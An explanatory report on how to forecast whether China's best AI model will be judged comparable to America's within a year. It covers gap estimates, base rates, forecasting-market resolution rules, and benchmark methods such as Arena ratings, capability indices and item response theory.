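# How likely Chinese frontier AI is to be judged comparable to American AI within a single year

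## What the question asks and what a forecaster needs to know first

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and forecasters are regularly asked whether China's best model will be "comparable" to America's by the end of a given year. These are mostly large language models, which extract patterns from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer.

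In autumn 2026, sources measured the gap between Chinese and American AI differently. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3% behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the leading downloadable model, which is Chinese, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported an 18-point gap on an index.

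Estimates of the gap in percentages, months and points cannot be averaged, and more measurements alone do not help. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, while 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from the same month, put China's best models six and a half months behind. The spread was at least as wide in June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cited David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, as saying that America led by six to nine months, and Stanford University's AI Index Report as saying that Chinese models had largely erased the lead. According to Axios, people in AI security largely agreed that China was catching up but disagreed about how quickly.

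There is also no agreed gap within which the two sides count as level. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington who wanted a larger American lead how far ahead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. She also notes that over the past year evaluations consistently showed Chinese models behind, while commentators kept describing China as catching up or even winning.

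### The companies and how they release their models

The frontier means the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. Outsiders can usually test only released models, so most measurements refer to the public frontier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their strongest models internally for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush to release theirs. The article therefore adds about two months to the American lead, which is its author's personal estimate.

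Five American companies matter most here. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. The other two are Meta, which owns Facebook, and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok and which some outlets now call SpaceXAI.

80,000 Hours divides Chinese AI developers into technology giants and a handful of start-ups. The giants include Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao. The start-ups include DeepSeek, the best known; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 came close enough to American models that the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

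The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) observes that both countries have several organisations near the frontier. The forecast depends on the best model from each country, whoever makes it. A setback at one company, such as the delay to Z.ai's releases that Tom's Hardware mentions, does not settle the question if Moonshot or DeepSeek releases a strong model in the same months.

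Chinese and American companies also differ in whether they publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Most of the Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, while most of the American companies don't. Anyone can download a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, and run it on their own machines, though its training data and code may well stay secret. Customers can use a closed model only by sending requests to the developer's servers. DeepSeek's R1 is open-weight, for example, and OpenAI's GPT-5 is closed.

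Exceptions include the Chinese company Alibaba, which has kept its Qwen 4 model closed, and the American company OpenAI, which published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Comparing open-weight with closed models is therefore not quite the same as comparing China with the United States, although writers often treat it that way. Raschka's chart of open-weight models, for instance, includes the American company Amazon's Ergo, at 177 days behind.

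Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the capabilities of AI models, found that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The two averages cover different periods as well as different groups of models. A forecaster who substitutes one for the other moves the starting point of the forecast by three months without any new evidence about China.

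Others can still learn from a model with closed weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one. A laboratory might send a stronger model a large set of programming problems, record the solutions and any visible reasoning, and train its own model to reproduce them. 80,000 Hours compares this to copying a top student's worked solutions. The technique is common across the industry. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, American agencies allege that Chinese developers used unauthorised access to extract restricted capabilities, which Beijing denies. Whether or not the allegation is true, distillation matters for a forecast with a deadline because a follower can distil only from a model that already exists and that it can reach, so this part of its work starts after the leader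 has finished that model.

### Tests, past cases and rules

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that different models can be compared. On one benchmark, LiveBench, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 in the autumn, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence described this as "comparable performance". He may be right about LiveBench, but a single benchmark covers only some of what people want from a model.

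Several organisations therefore combine many benchmarks into one number. The company Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index, which shows the 18-point gap, and Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Points on one index can't be converted to points on the other at a fixed rate.

Forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often the event in question happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. In Epoch AI's data, which run to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. If the reference class is the calendar years 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the event is a Chinese model taking the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the base rate is zero out of three.

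That is a very small class, and three years without an event is weak evidence that one is impossible. The result also depends heavily on the choice of class. Suppose the cases are American models that once held the lead, and the event is a Chinese model later reaching the same score. The same data are then much more favorable to China, because they show Chinese models repeatedly reaching American capability levels after a lag of four to 14 months. Both counts are correct, but they answer different questions.

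Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether the answer to a forecasting question is Yes or No. Good criteria settle ambiguous cases before anyone makes a forecast. For example, the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, includes a similar prediction about China taking the lead, due for grading in October 2026. One test is first place on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' blind votes between pairs of answers. The report noted that Chinese models had reached the top five but that none had "taken and held first place". A Chinese model that led for one weekend would pass a test of reaching first place but might fail a test of holding it, so two forecasters with identical views about Chinese AI could make opposite forecasts.

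### Why a year is a hard window

Twelve months is a long time in this industry for both the leader and the follower. American companies release new models every few weeks. Epoch AI's table lists five releases from three companies in five weeks at the end of 2025: GPT-5.1 on 13 November, Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, GPT-5.2 on 11 December and Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December. Most releases do not raise the frontier, but a follower cannot know in advance which ones will. Of these five, only Gemini 3 Pro set a new high on the ECI.

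Over longer periods, the record ECI score has risen fairly steadily. Epoch AI estimates the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The record was about 137 points that month and about 147 in April 2025.

A follower's model can fall quickly in the rankings when competitors release newer ones, as happened to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July 2026, shortly after its release, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, The Korea Times reported. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had all released newer models in the meantime.

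A forecaster must decide what the Chinese model has to match, because the question has two possible readings that can lead to opposite answers on the same facts.

On the fixed-target reading, a Chinese model must match a named American model, or a named score, within twelve months. In June, *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reported that the founder of Z.ai had made a forecast of this kind, telling Musk that China would match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before the end of the year. Musk expected it to take longer. By late November Anthropic's leading public model was Claude Fable 5.2, but the forecast is still judged against Fable 5, the model it named.

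On the moving-target reading, a Chinese model must, at some point in the year, match the best American model at that time. The release of Fable 5.2 matters a great deal on this reading.

Matching the model that leads in January is much easier than matching the one that leads in December. Suppose that a follower begins the year 8 ECI points behind, the average gap Epoch AI found between open-weight and closed models in 2026, and that the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year. By December, the follower needs to gain 8 points to match the January leader and 22 to match the December leader. Gaining 22 points means improving more than one and a half times as fast as the frontier. If the follower improves only as fast as the frontier, it finishes the year 6 points ahead of the January leader but still 8 points behind the December leader. Real progress comes in jumps, so a follower may briefly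 come within 8 points when it releases a model shortly before the leader does.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows the same split between a fixed target and a moving one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. By that measure, China took about six months to reach the fixed target. But CAISI found in the same assessment that GLM-5.2 lagged behind the American frontier, which is the moving target.

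If China stays seven months behind, the answer could therefore be Yes every year for the fixed target and No every year for the moving target. Headlines about China "catching up" rarely specify which target applies. The phrase "at some time in the year" also matters, because a question about the best moment of 2026 is easier for China than a question about 31 December. Kimi K3's standing, for example, was much better in July than in September.

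## Wording the question so that "comparable" can be resolved

The question of whether Chinese frontier AI will be "judged comparable" to American AI "within the year" does not specify which companies are Chinese, which of their products count, how close those products must come to American ones, who decides, or on what date. Forecasting platforms have been writing rules for such questions since 2023.

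On Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy shares that pay one dollar if the event happens, so a price of eight cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 8%. Manifold works similarly, but with play money. Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and the RAND Forecasting Initiative collect probabilities from forecasters and combine them. Most of their questions about China refer to the LMArena leaderboard, formerly called Chatbot Arena and now Arena.

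### Which companies are Chinese, and what they must produce

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by...* (2024) concerned a top-three place on Arena. An organisation counted as Chinese if it had its headquarters in mainland China, did most of its language-model work there, or was at least half owned or controlled by mainland entities. Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, which covers 2026, requires a company to have its headquarters in China and also to be Chinese by ownership or by where it operates. A start-up that moved its headquarters to Singapore but kept its researchers in Beijing would count as Chinese under RAND's definition but not under Polymarket's. Polymarket also lists eleven companies by name, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, so the difference would matter only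 for a newcomer or a company that moved.

The question could also define a model's nationality by where it was trained. Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained...* (2024) asked whether a Chinese firm would train a frontier model on American cloud computers before 2025. Forecasters gave this 15%, and it resolved No. Such a model would have counted as American under this definition, even though a Chinese firm had designed and owned it. Outsiders can rarely check where a company trained a model, which is reason enough to leave the criterion out.

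The simplest solution is to use somebody else's list. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model...*, a question about very large training runs, takes each developer's nationality from the country column in Epoch AI's table of models. This gives the question writer less control but avoids arguments over which country a developer belongs to.

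"Frontier output" usually means models, but it can also include research. Alongside its prediction about the leaderboards, State of AI predicts that a laboratory in China will make a significant research breakthrough, which a paper could satisfy without a strong model behind it. Most questions also require, at least in effect, that the model be publicly available, since Arena's voters can only rate models they can try. An exception is Manifold's *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math...*, which concerned a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The Chinese model could remain internal as long as its score became public and Epoch AI verified it.

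### How close is close enough

The question of whether Chinese AI was comparable to American AI got several answers in the first three months of 2025. On 23 January, DeepSeek's R1 ranked third overall on Arena, and RAND's question resolved Yes, 108 days after it opened. According to DeepSeek's own figures, as cited in State of AI, R1 also scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, such as 79.8% to 79.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

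OpenAI had meanwhile published results for a newer model, o3. Manifold's *Will a Chinese AI developer announce a model rivaling o3 performance...* required a major Chinese developer to tie or beat any one of six of those results by February 2025. The six included 96.7% on AIME 2024 and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software on which R1 scored 49.2%. The market's probability was 20% on 8 January and 2% on 31 January, eight days after RAND's question had resolved in China's favour because of R1. In March, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all OpenAI...* (2025) was 26.1% for the end of that month, and the question resolved No. Within one quarter, China had a model that was in third place and roughly level with o1, but well short of o3 and not ahead of OpenAI on Arena. Each of these comparisons is a defensible reading of "comparable".

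A rule based on rank can mislead because companies enter several versions of the same model. Cherry AI's *モデルランキング* (2026) ("model ranking") reproduces Arena's text leaderboard from 29 March 2026, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 held the first two places, with and without extended reasoning. A Chinese model in third place would have trailed only one company. A third version of Claude could have pushed that model out of the top three without any real change in the gap between the two companies' models.

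A rule for Arena should state its margin in points rather than percentages, because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary and only the differences between scores carry meaning. The market summary in Polymarket's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?* (2025) listed Alibaba's Qwen at 1,449 in mid-May 2026, behind four American companies above 1,480. The 31-point gap to 1,480 is 2.1% of that score. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, nothing about the models would change, but the same gap would be 6.5% of 480.

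Some sources use "comparable" to compare a model with older rivals. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed at a level comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier. Quoting that finding without the time gap makes a lag look like parity. The comparison date also matters for Arena's scores. Google led with 1,452 when Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first...* (2025) opened in November 2025. If scores from different months can be compared, Qwen's 1,449 the following May was three points behind Google's November score and more than 30 behind the leaders in May.

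A named score removes much of the ambiguity. The forecasters at Sentinel defined a "Fable-level" Chinese model as one with an ECI score of at least 160, and gave a 73% chance (range 65% to 80%) that one would exist by March 2027. In April, they had given 15 December 2026 as the expected arrival date of an open-source model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos. When a reader asked how the two forecasts fitted together, the forecasters said they considered them consistent. However, the April forecast was about open-source models rather than Chinese ones, gave an expected date rather than the probability of arrival by a given month, and lacked a score that anyone could look up to settle it.

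### Who decides, and on which day

The most lenient way to judge comparability is to accept developers' own claims. Manifold's market on rivalling o3 accepted results that companies announced. According to NDTV, Alibaba claimed in July 2026 that its Qwen3.8 Max Preview was second only to Claude Fable 5. If such claims count, a press release could be enough to resolve the question for that year.

Requiring independent testing solves this problem but adds uncertainty about whether the test will be done. For Manifold's FrontierMath market to resolve yes, a Chinese developer had to report a score above 25.2%, which OpenAI had reported for o3 on 20 December 2024, and Epoch AI had to verify the result by the end of 2025. Traders soon began to argue about whether Epoch would do so. One doubted that Epoch would share its problems with Chinese companies, and another pointed out that running the test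 might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A third thought a capable Chinese model would very likely exist and saw the testing as the main uncertainty. The market's price, which was 23% in July 2025 and 15% on 14 December, therefore reflected expectations about both Chinese models and Epoch's testing. A trader who saw a 60% chance that a capable model would exist, and a 40% chance that Epoch would then confirm it in time, should have priced the market at only 24%.

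A panel can weigh evidence that no table contains. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of possible forecasting questions, words many of them so that a "resolution council" would decide the answer by subjective judgement. State of AI's criteria require something similar in practice, since they include a Chinese lead strong enough to affect how practitioners see the field. The drawback is that forecasters then have to predict how the panel will judge as well as how the models will perform.

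Good Judgment Open takes a single reading, at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time on 13 November 2026. Polymarket's year-end market accepts a reading "at any point" before the end of the year. But its title suggests a reading on the last day, and its rules later mention the market's "check time" as if there were only one, so a short-lived Chinese lead in summer could well end in a dispute. The two rules can give very different probabilities. If a Chinese model leads for exactly three weeks of the year, a question about any moment is certain to resolve Yes, while a question about one randomly chosen day has a 21 in 365 chance, or about 6%.

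The period covered by RAND's "next 12 months" also depends on the date of each forecast. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024), a forecast made on 31 October 2024 covers the period to 31 October 2025. Two people who both said 25%, but a month apart, were therefore answering slightly different questions.

### Prices and outcomes

Kalshi has offered nearly the same contract for 2025 and 2026. Robinhood's *Will a Chinese AI model reach #1 this year?* lists the 2025 rules, and Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?* lists the 2026 rules. Both require a Chinese model to rank first and allow ties only with other Chinese models.

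| Question | What had to happen on Arena | Probability or price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, from October 2024 | Rank 1, 2 or 3 overall within 12 months | about 28% in late October 2024, 24% in late November, 30% at the close | Yes, 23 January 2025 |
| Metaculus, March 2025 | Score above every OpenAI model at the end of March | 26.1% | No |
| Kalshi for 2025, on Robinhood | Alone in first place at some time before 2026 | 3% on 17 December 2025 | No |
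| Polymarket, to 30 June 2026 | Highest score, with a tie sufficient | 2% in mid-May 2026 | No |
| Polymarket, to 31 December 2026 | Strictly highest score at any point | 9% on 13 May 2026, 8% on 20 May | Runs to the end of 2026 |
| Kalshi for 2026, on Solflare | Alone in first place at some time before 2027 | 12% on 8 June 2026 | Runs to the end of 2026 |

State of AI reports that no Chinese model had reached first place on Arena by July 2026, and the outcomes of Kalshi's 2025 contract and Polymarket's June market follow from that.

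In mid-May, Polymarket's traders gave a 2% chance of a Chinese first place by the end of June and a 9% chance of one by the end of December. It makes sense that the December figure was higher. That market had a stricter rule on ties, but it allowed six more months, and the extra time evidently mattered more. The exact probabilities are less reliable than their order. By 20 May, only 140 traders had taken part in the year-end market, with a total volume of about $13,000. Small probabilities on such markets also tend to stay somewhat too high, because a trader who thinks a Chinese lead is impossible has to pay 92 cents in May to receive a dollar in December, a modest return for tying up money that long.

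RAND's question resolved Yes after forecasters had given it a 30% chance. One outcome is weak evidence about whether 30% was a poor forecast. The choice of threshold did matter, though, because no Chinese model ranked first on the same leaderboard for at least another year and a half.

### How Metaculus could resolve Yes when China had never led

The results on Metaculus appear to contradict Epoch AI's finding that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (Metaculus, 2024) opened on 11 January 2024 and resolved Yes on 15 February, with the community at 81%. A broader question, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023), had resolved Yes in September 2023, at 85%. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved Yes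 in May 2024, at 83%. When the first two of these questions resolved, OpenAI's GPT-4 was still first on the ECI, which it led for about a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI.

The explanation is most probably the word "frontier". A related Metaculus question, which Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement...* reproduces, named four frontier laboratories as of April 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. It added that Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would join them if they increased their training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) about tenfold. That question used "frontier" to mean developers above a certain size, since four laboratories cannot all have the best model, and more compute would not be enough to qualify if the test were quality.

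The January 2024 question probably used a similar threshold. It belonged to a tournament about Chinese AI chips, which *Metaculus launches round 2 of the Chinese AI Chips Tournament* announced, and training scale is the natural thing to measure in that context. If the largest training run used 100 units of compute and every model with at least 10 units counts as frontier, a Chinese model trained with 12 units qualifies, even if every American model above the threshold is more capable. Metaculus can then correctly resolve Yes while Epoch correctly reports an unbroken American lead.

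These three questions resolved Yes because Chinese or other non-democratic developers reached a certain size, so they cannot serve as past cases of China matching the United States. A forecaster who added them to the leaderboard questions would raise the base rate by counting events of a different kind.

### Four hard cases

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, within hours of its launch, NDTV reported. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, told reporters that this marked a moment when open-source Chinese models were surpassing closed American ones, according to Fortune (2026). On the text leaderboard, however, Claude Fable 5 was still first in early September, according to 0dev's *Chinese AI models surge in Arena rankings*, an unsigned summary and therefore thin evidence.

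If an expert's statement were enough, the answer for 2026 would be Yes. Kimi K3's result does not count under Polymarket's year-end rules, which specify the overall text leaderboard, and would not count under RAND's, which required the "Overall" category. State of AI excludes a win on a narrow subtask. The rules of Polymarket's June market specified only the "Chatbot Arena LLM Leaderboard", without a category, so if Moonshot had launched the model three weeks earlier, holders of Yes shares could have argued that its result counted.

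If Alibaba and Anthropic shared the highest score, Polymarket's June market would have resolved Yes and its year-end market would not. Good Judgment Open would go by the number of votes. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, a copy of a Polymarket question for the end of 2025, had the strangest rule, which awarded a tie to the company that came first in alphabetical order. Alibaba would have beaten Anthropic, Moonshot would have lost to Anthropic but beaten OpenAI, and Z.ai would have lost even to xAI. Accrue's *Best Chinese AI Company end of June?* separates models of equal rank by their unrounded scores, which is less arbitrary, although the differences may be too small to mean anything.

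Models rarely have exactly the same score, but statistical ties are normal. In the Cherry AI copy from March, the leading model had 1,504 points, give or take six, and the next three had 1,500, 1,493 and 1,491. The range of plausible ranks for each of the four included first place.

Kalshi's contracts for 2025 and 2026 have almost the same title but set quite different standards. The 2025 rule used the leaderboard's "Rank (UB)" column, which gives each model the best rank that its margin of error allows. The 2026 rule uses the plain "Rank" column, where a one-point lead can be enough for sole first place. On the March figures, four models would have tied for first under the 2025 rule, while Claude Opus 4.6 led alone under the 2026 rule.

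Good Judgment Open's question for November 2026 still refers to "Rank (UB)", although the copy from March has "Rank" and "Rank Spread" instead. Polymarket's year-end rules cover the leaderboard becoming unavailable but not a change in how it works. They do require "style control", an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, to be off. Traders in Manifold's FrontierMath market knew in advance what would happen if the benchmark changed. The market's creator would try to compare like with like, and if that proved impossible, the market would pay out at its current price.

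Arena cannot rank a stronger American model that nobody outside the company can use, so such a model has no effect on any of the leaderboard questions. ChinaTalk allowed about two months for such models, which is 2.3 points at the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year. China is therefore more likely to be judged comparable if the question covers only released models, and more likely still if American companies hold their best models back for longer. A rule that counted internal models would come closer to what governments want to know, but it would be almost impossible to apply because it would depend on what the companies chose to disclose.

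### Strict, middle and loose

Three wordings of different strength cover most of these uses of "comparable". They share the following rules, which apply to any calendar year.

The measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because Epoch's table gives each model's score, release date and developer's country. A model is Chinese or American if the table lists its developer under that country. A model counts from the day outside users can first download or use it, so internal models do not count. All scores come from the table as of 31 January of the following year, and models that Epoch has not scored by then are left out. If Epoch stops publishing the index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index replaces it.

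- **Strict:** At some moment in the year, a Chinese model has a higher score than every American model released by that moment. A tie is not enough.
- **Middle:** On some day in the year, a Chinese model's score at least equals the best American score as it stood 90 days earlier. It must also at least equal the best American score of 1 January.
- **Loose:** By 31 December, a Chinese model's score at least equals the best American score of 1 January.

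The target is fixed in the loose wording but moves in the other two, so the middle wording needs its second condition to keep the three in order of strictness. Without that condition, a Chinese model could pass the middle wording in January by matching the American leader of the previous October and still fall short of the loose standard. With it, every strict Yes is also a middle Yes, and every middle Yes is also a loose Yes, so a forecaster's three probabilities must never decrease from strict to loose.

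If China stayed seven months behind all year, only the loose question would resolve Yes, and it would do so around 1 August. If the gap stayed at 80 days, the middle question would also resolve Yes. The strict question requires China to lead for at least a day.

Kimi K3's first place in coding would not by itself satisfy any of the three wordings. If Epoch changed its method, the change would affect both countries' models in the same table, so old scores would not be compared with new ones, though the change could still favour one country. All three wordings still depend on Epoch's testing, a dependence that troubled Manifold's traders. A forecaster should lower the probability somewhat to allow for a strong Chinese model that appears in December and has no score by the end of January.

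The 90-day threshold in the middle wording is a convention, equal to about three and a half ECI points at a rate of 14 points a year. Raschka estimated a gap of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and although he measured it in his own way, a model at that distance could miss the threshold by three days. It is therefore better to fix the threshold before looking at the current gap, and to check how the answer changes at 60 and 120 days.

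## Choosing what or who does the judging

All three wordings rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but most published claims about the gap come from other judges. In July 2026, several of these judges assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and reached very different results. Arena's voters ranked it first at building web interfaces. *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026) reports that the testing company Vals AI ranked it second overall, behind Claude Fable 5, and that Artificial Analysis found it comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both of which already had successors. A week after the release, government testers in Britain and the United States reported that Kimi K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of the leading American models.

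They may all be right, because each measured something different. A forecaster asked in July whether China had a comparable model needed to know whose opinion would count.

### Votes on Arena

Arena turns its users' blind votes into a rating for each model, chosen so that the differences between ratings fit the votes as closely as possible. The scale follows the convention of chess ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If one model leads another by d points, and we leave ties aside, the chance that a voter prefers the leader is

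P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Stanford University's AI Index Report expresses the gap as a percentage of the rating. It put the American lead at 9.3% in January 2024, 1.7% in February 2025 and 2.7% in March 2026, when the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464. The last figure is 39 points divided by 1,464. That percentage means very little because Arena's zero point is arbitrary, but the 39-point difference can be used to estimate how often voters would choose each model. By the formula, they would choose the American model about 56% of the time.

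The increase from 1.7% to 2.7% also looks different when converted to votes. If the best Chinese model had about 1,350 points in February 2025 (an illustrative assumption), the American lead was 23 points and the win rate 53%. The lead therefore grew by three votes in every hundred. A question writer could state the threshold as a win rate, for example by defining "comparable" to mean that voters prefer the American model at most 55% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points. China would have missed that threshold by four points in March 2026.

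Arena's users bring new requests every day, so developers can't train a model on the questions in advance, but they can train it to write in a way that voters like. Voters may also miss errors, especially when checking an answer takes an expert.

Kimi K3's results show how much the choice of judge can matter. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 scored 1,679 in Arena's front-end coding category, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The article calls this a wide margin, although a 48-point lead over Fable 5 means a win rate of only 57%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%. Almost anyone can say which of two web pages is better, but very few people can compare two pieces of research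 mathematics.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 also did well on ordinary text requests, finishing ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Arena is probably the judge most likely to find a Chinese model comparable, and its results appear within days of a release.

### Averages of test scores

Other judges give models a fixed set of tasks and average the results. One, LiveBench, regularly adds new questions and marks answers against known solutions. The Straits Times reported that Bloomberg Intelligence used LiveBench to measure how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones. It found a gap of 15% early in 2026, 9% in May, 6% in June and 3% by early October.

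A gap of this kind can shrink even if the follower isn't catching up. Once the best models solve nearly every task in a test, the test is saturated, and a better model has little room to show that it is better. Suppose that the leader's odds of solving a task are always three times the follower's. As both improve, their scores converge anyway:

| Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Gap as a share of the leader's score |
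|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25 | 50% |
| 90% | 75% | 15 | 17% |
| 97% | 91.5% | 5.5 | 6% |

We can convert the LiveBench scores to odds to test whether saturation explains the trend. In October, the American model's score of 83.4 meant odds of 5.0 to 1 and the Chinese model's 81.1 meant 4.3 to 1, a ratio of about 1.2. If the American leader scored between 70 and 80 early in the year, a 15% gap meant a ratio of 1.6 to 1.9. The ratio fell considerably, so saturation can't fully explain the trend. Chinese models did catch up on LiveBench's tasks, but this doesn't show that they caught up on anything else.

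The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index showed a much larger gap in late November. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, or 28% fewer.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index as a weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each have a quarter of the weight. Five of the nine tests, with 60% of the weight, require the model to do work such as changing software or operating business applications. The largest of these in knowledge work, AA-Briefcase, has 91 tasks from simulated business projects, with thousands of documents to search. These tasks are much harder to saturate than exam questions.

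Artificial Analysis often changes the tests in its Intelligence Index. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced its predecessor, even though no model had become worse. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because models had saturated it. It also gave more weight to tests with private questions to prevent gaming.

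Changes like these can change the gap between two countries even if neither releases a new model. If a new test replaces an old one and keeps its weight, the overall gap changes by that weight multiplied by the difference between the gaps on the two tests. For example, if the weight is 15% and the Chinese model was 5 points behind on the old test but is 45 points behind on the new one, the overall gap grows by 0.15 × 40, or 6 points.

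The index gap changed a lot in the second half of 2026. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5 at 60 and the best Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, at 44. Fable 5 was unavailable to customers at the time, and the best available model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 56. The gap was 16 points with Fable 5 included and 12 without it. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3 within three points of Fable 5. By late November the gap was 18 points.

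One Chinese release explains most of the narrowing in July. The later widening has at least two causes: American companies released stronger models, and Artificial Analysis changed its method. Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added tests, such as one that measures how often a model invents facts. That suggests the new method accounts for only part of the change, but separating the two effects requires scoring the same pair of models under both the old and new methods. Until someone does that, the difference between 3 and 18 points shouldn't be used to measure how quickly China fell further behind.

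Artificial Analysis also uses AI models to grade answers. On AA-Briefcase, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share the grading, so that no single company's model can favour its own company's models. All three companies are American, so if their models share preferences that Chinese models don't, this panel would not remove the resulting bias. There is no estimate of its size, and it may be negligible.

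Saturated tests can hide a gap between models, as a measurement from 2025 illustrates. 鉅亨網's *中國AI勢不可擋！從追趕到超越 中美差距縮短至3個月*, an article on a Taiwanese financial news site, summarised an Artificial Analysis report on the second quarter of that year. The report found that China's lag had fallen from more than a year to less than three months. It combined seven benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and a general knowledge test called MMLU-Pro, and rated DeepSeek's R1-0528 the best Chinese model. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, later published scores for R1-0528 beside those of the newer GPT-5. R1-0528 nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, with 89.0% to 89.8%, but scored 36.0% to GPT-5's 65.6% on a cyber test, CVE-Bench. An average that relied on tests like MMLU-Pro could hardly have shown a large gap, even if one existed.

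### Item response theory

A simple average treats a five-point gap on an easy test in the same way as a five-point gap on a hard one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, avoids this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tasks together. The version that CAISI uses has one equation:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a particular model solves a particular task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ (sigma), defined as σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts the difference θ − δ into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher.

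CAISI records which models solved which tasks, then uses a computer to estimate the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit those results. A task that every model solves adds almost no information about which model is better, so saturated tests distort the ability estimates less than they distort an average.

CAISI scales the abilities so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, which makes one unit of θ about 174 points. Arena uses the same 400-point convention, but its scores are based on voters' preferences rather than on solved tasks.

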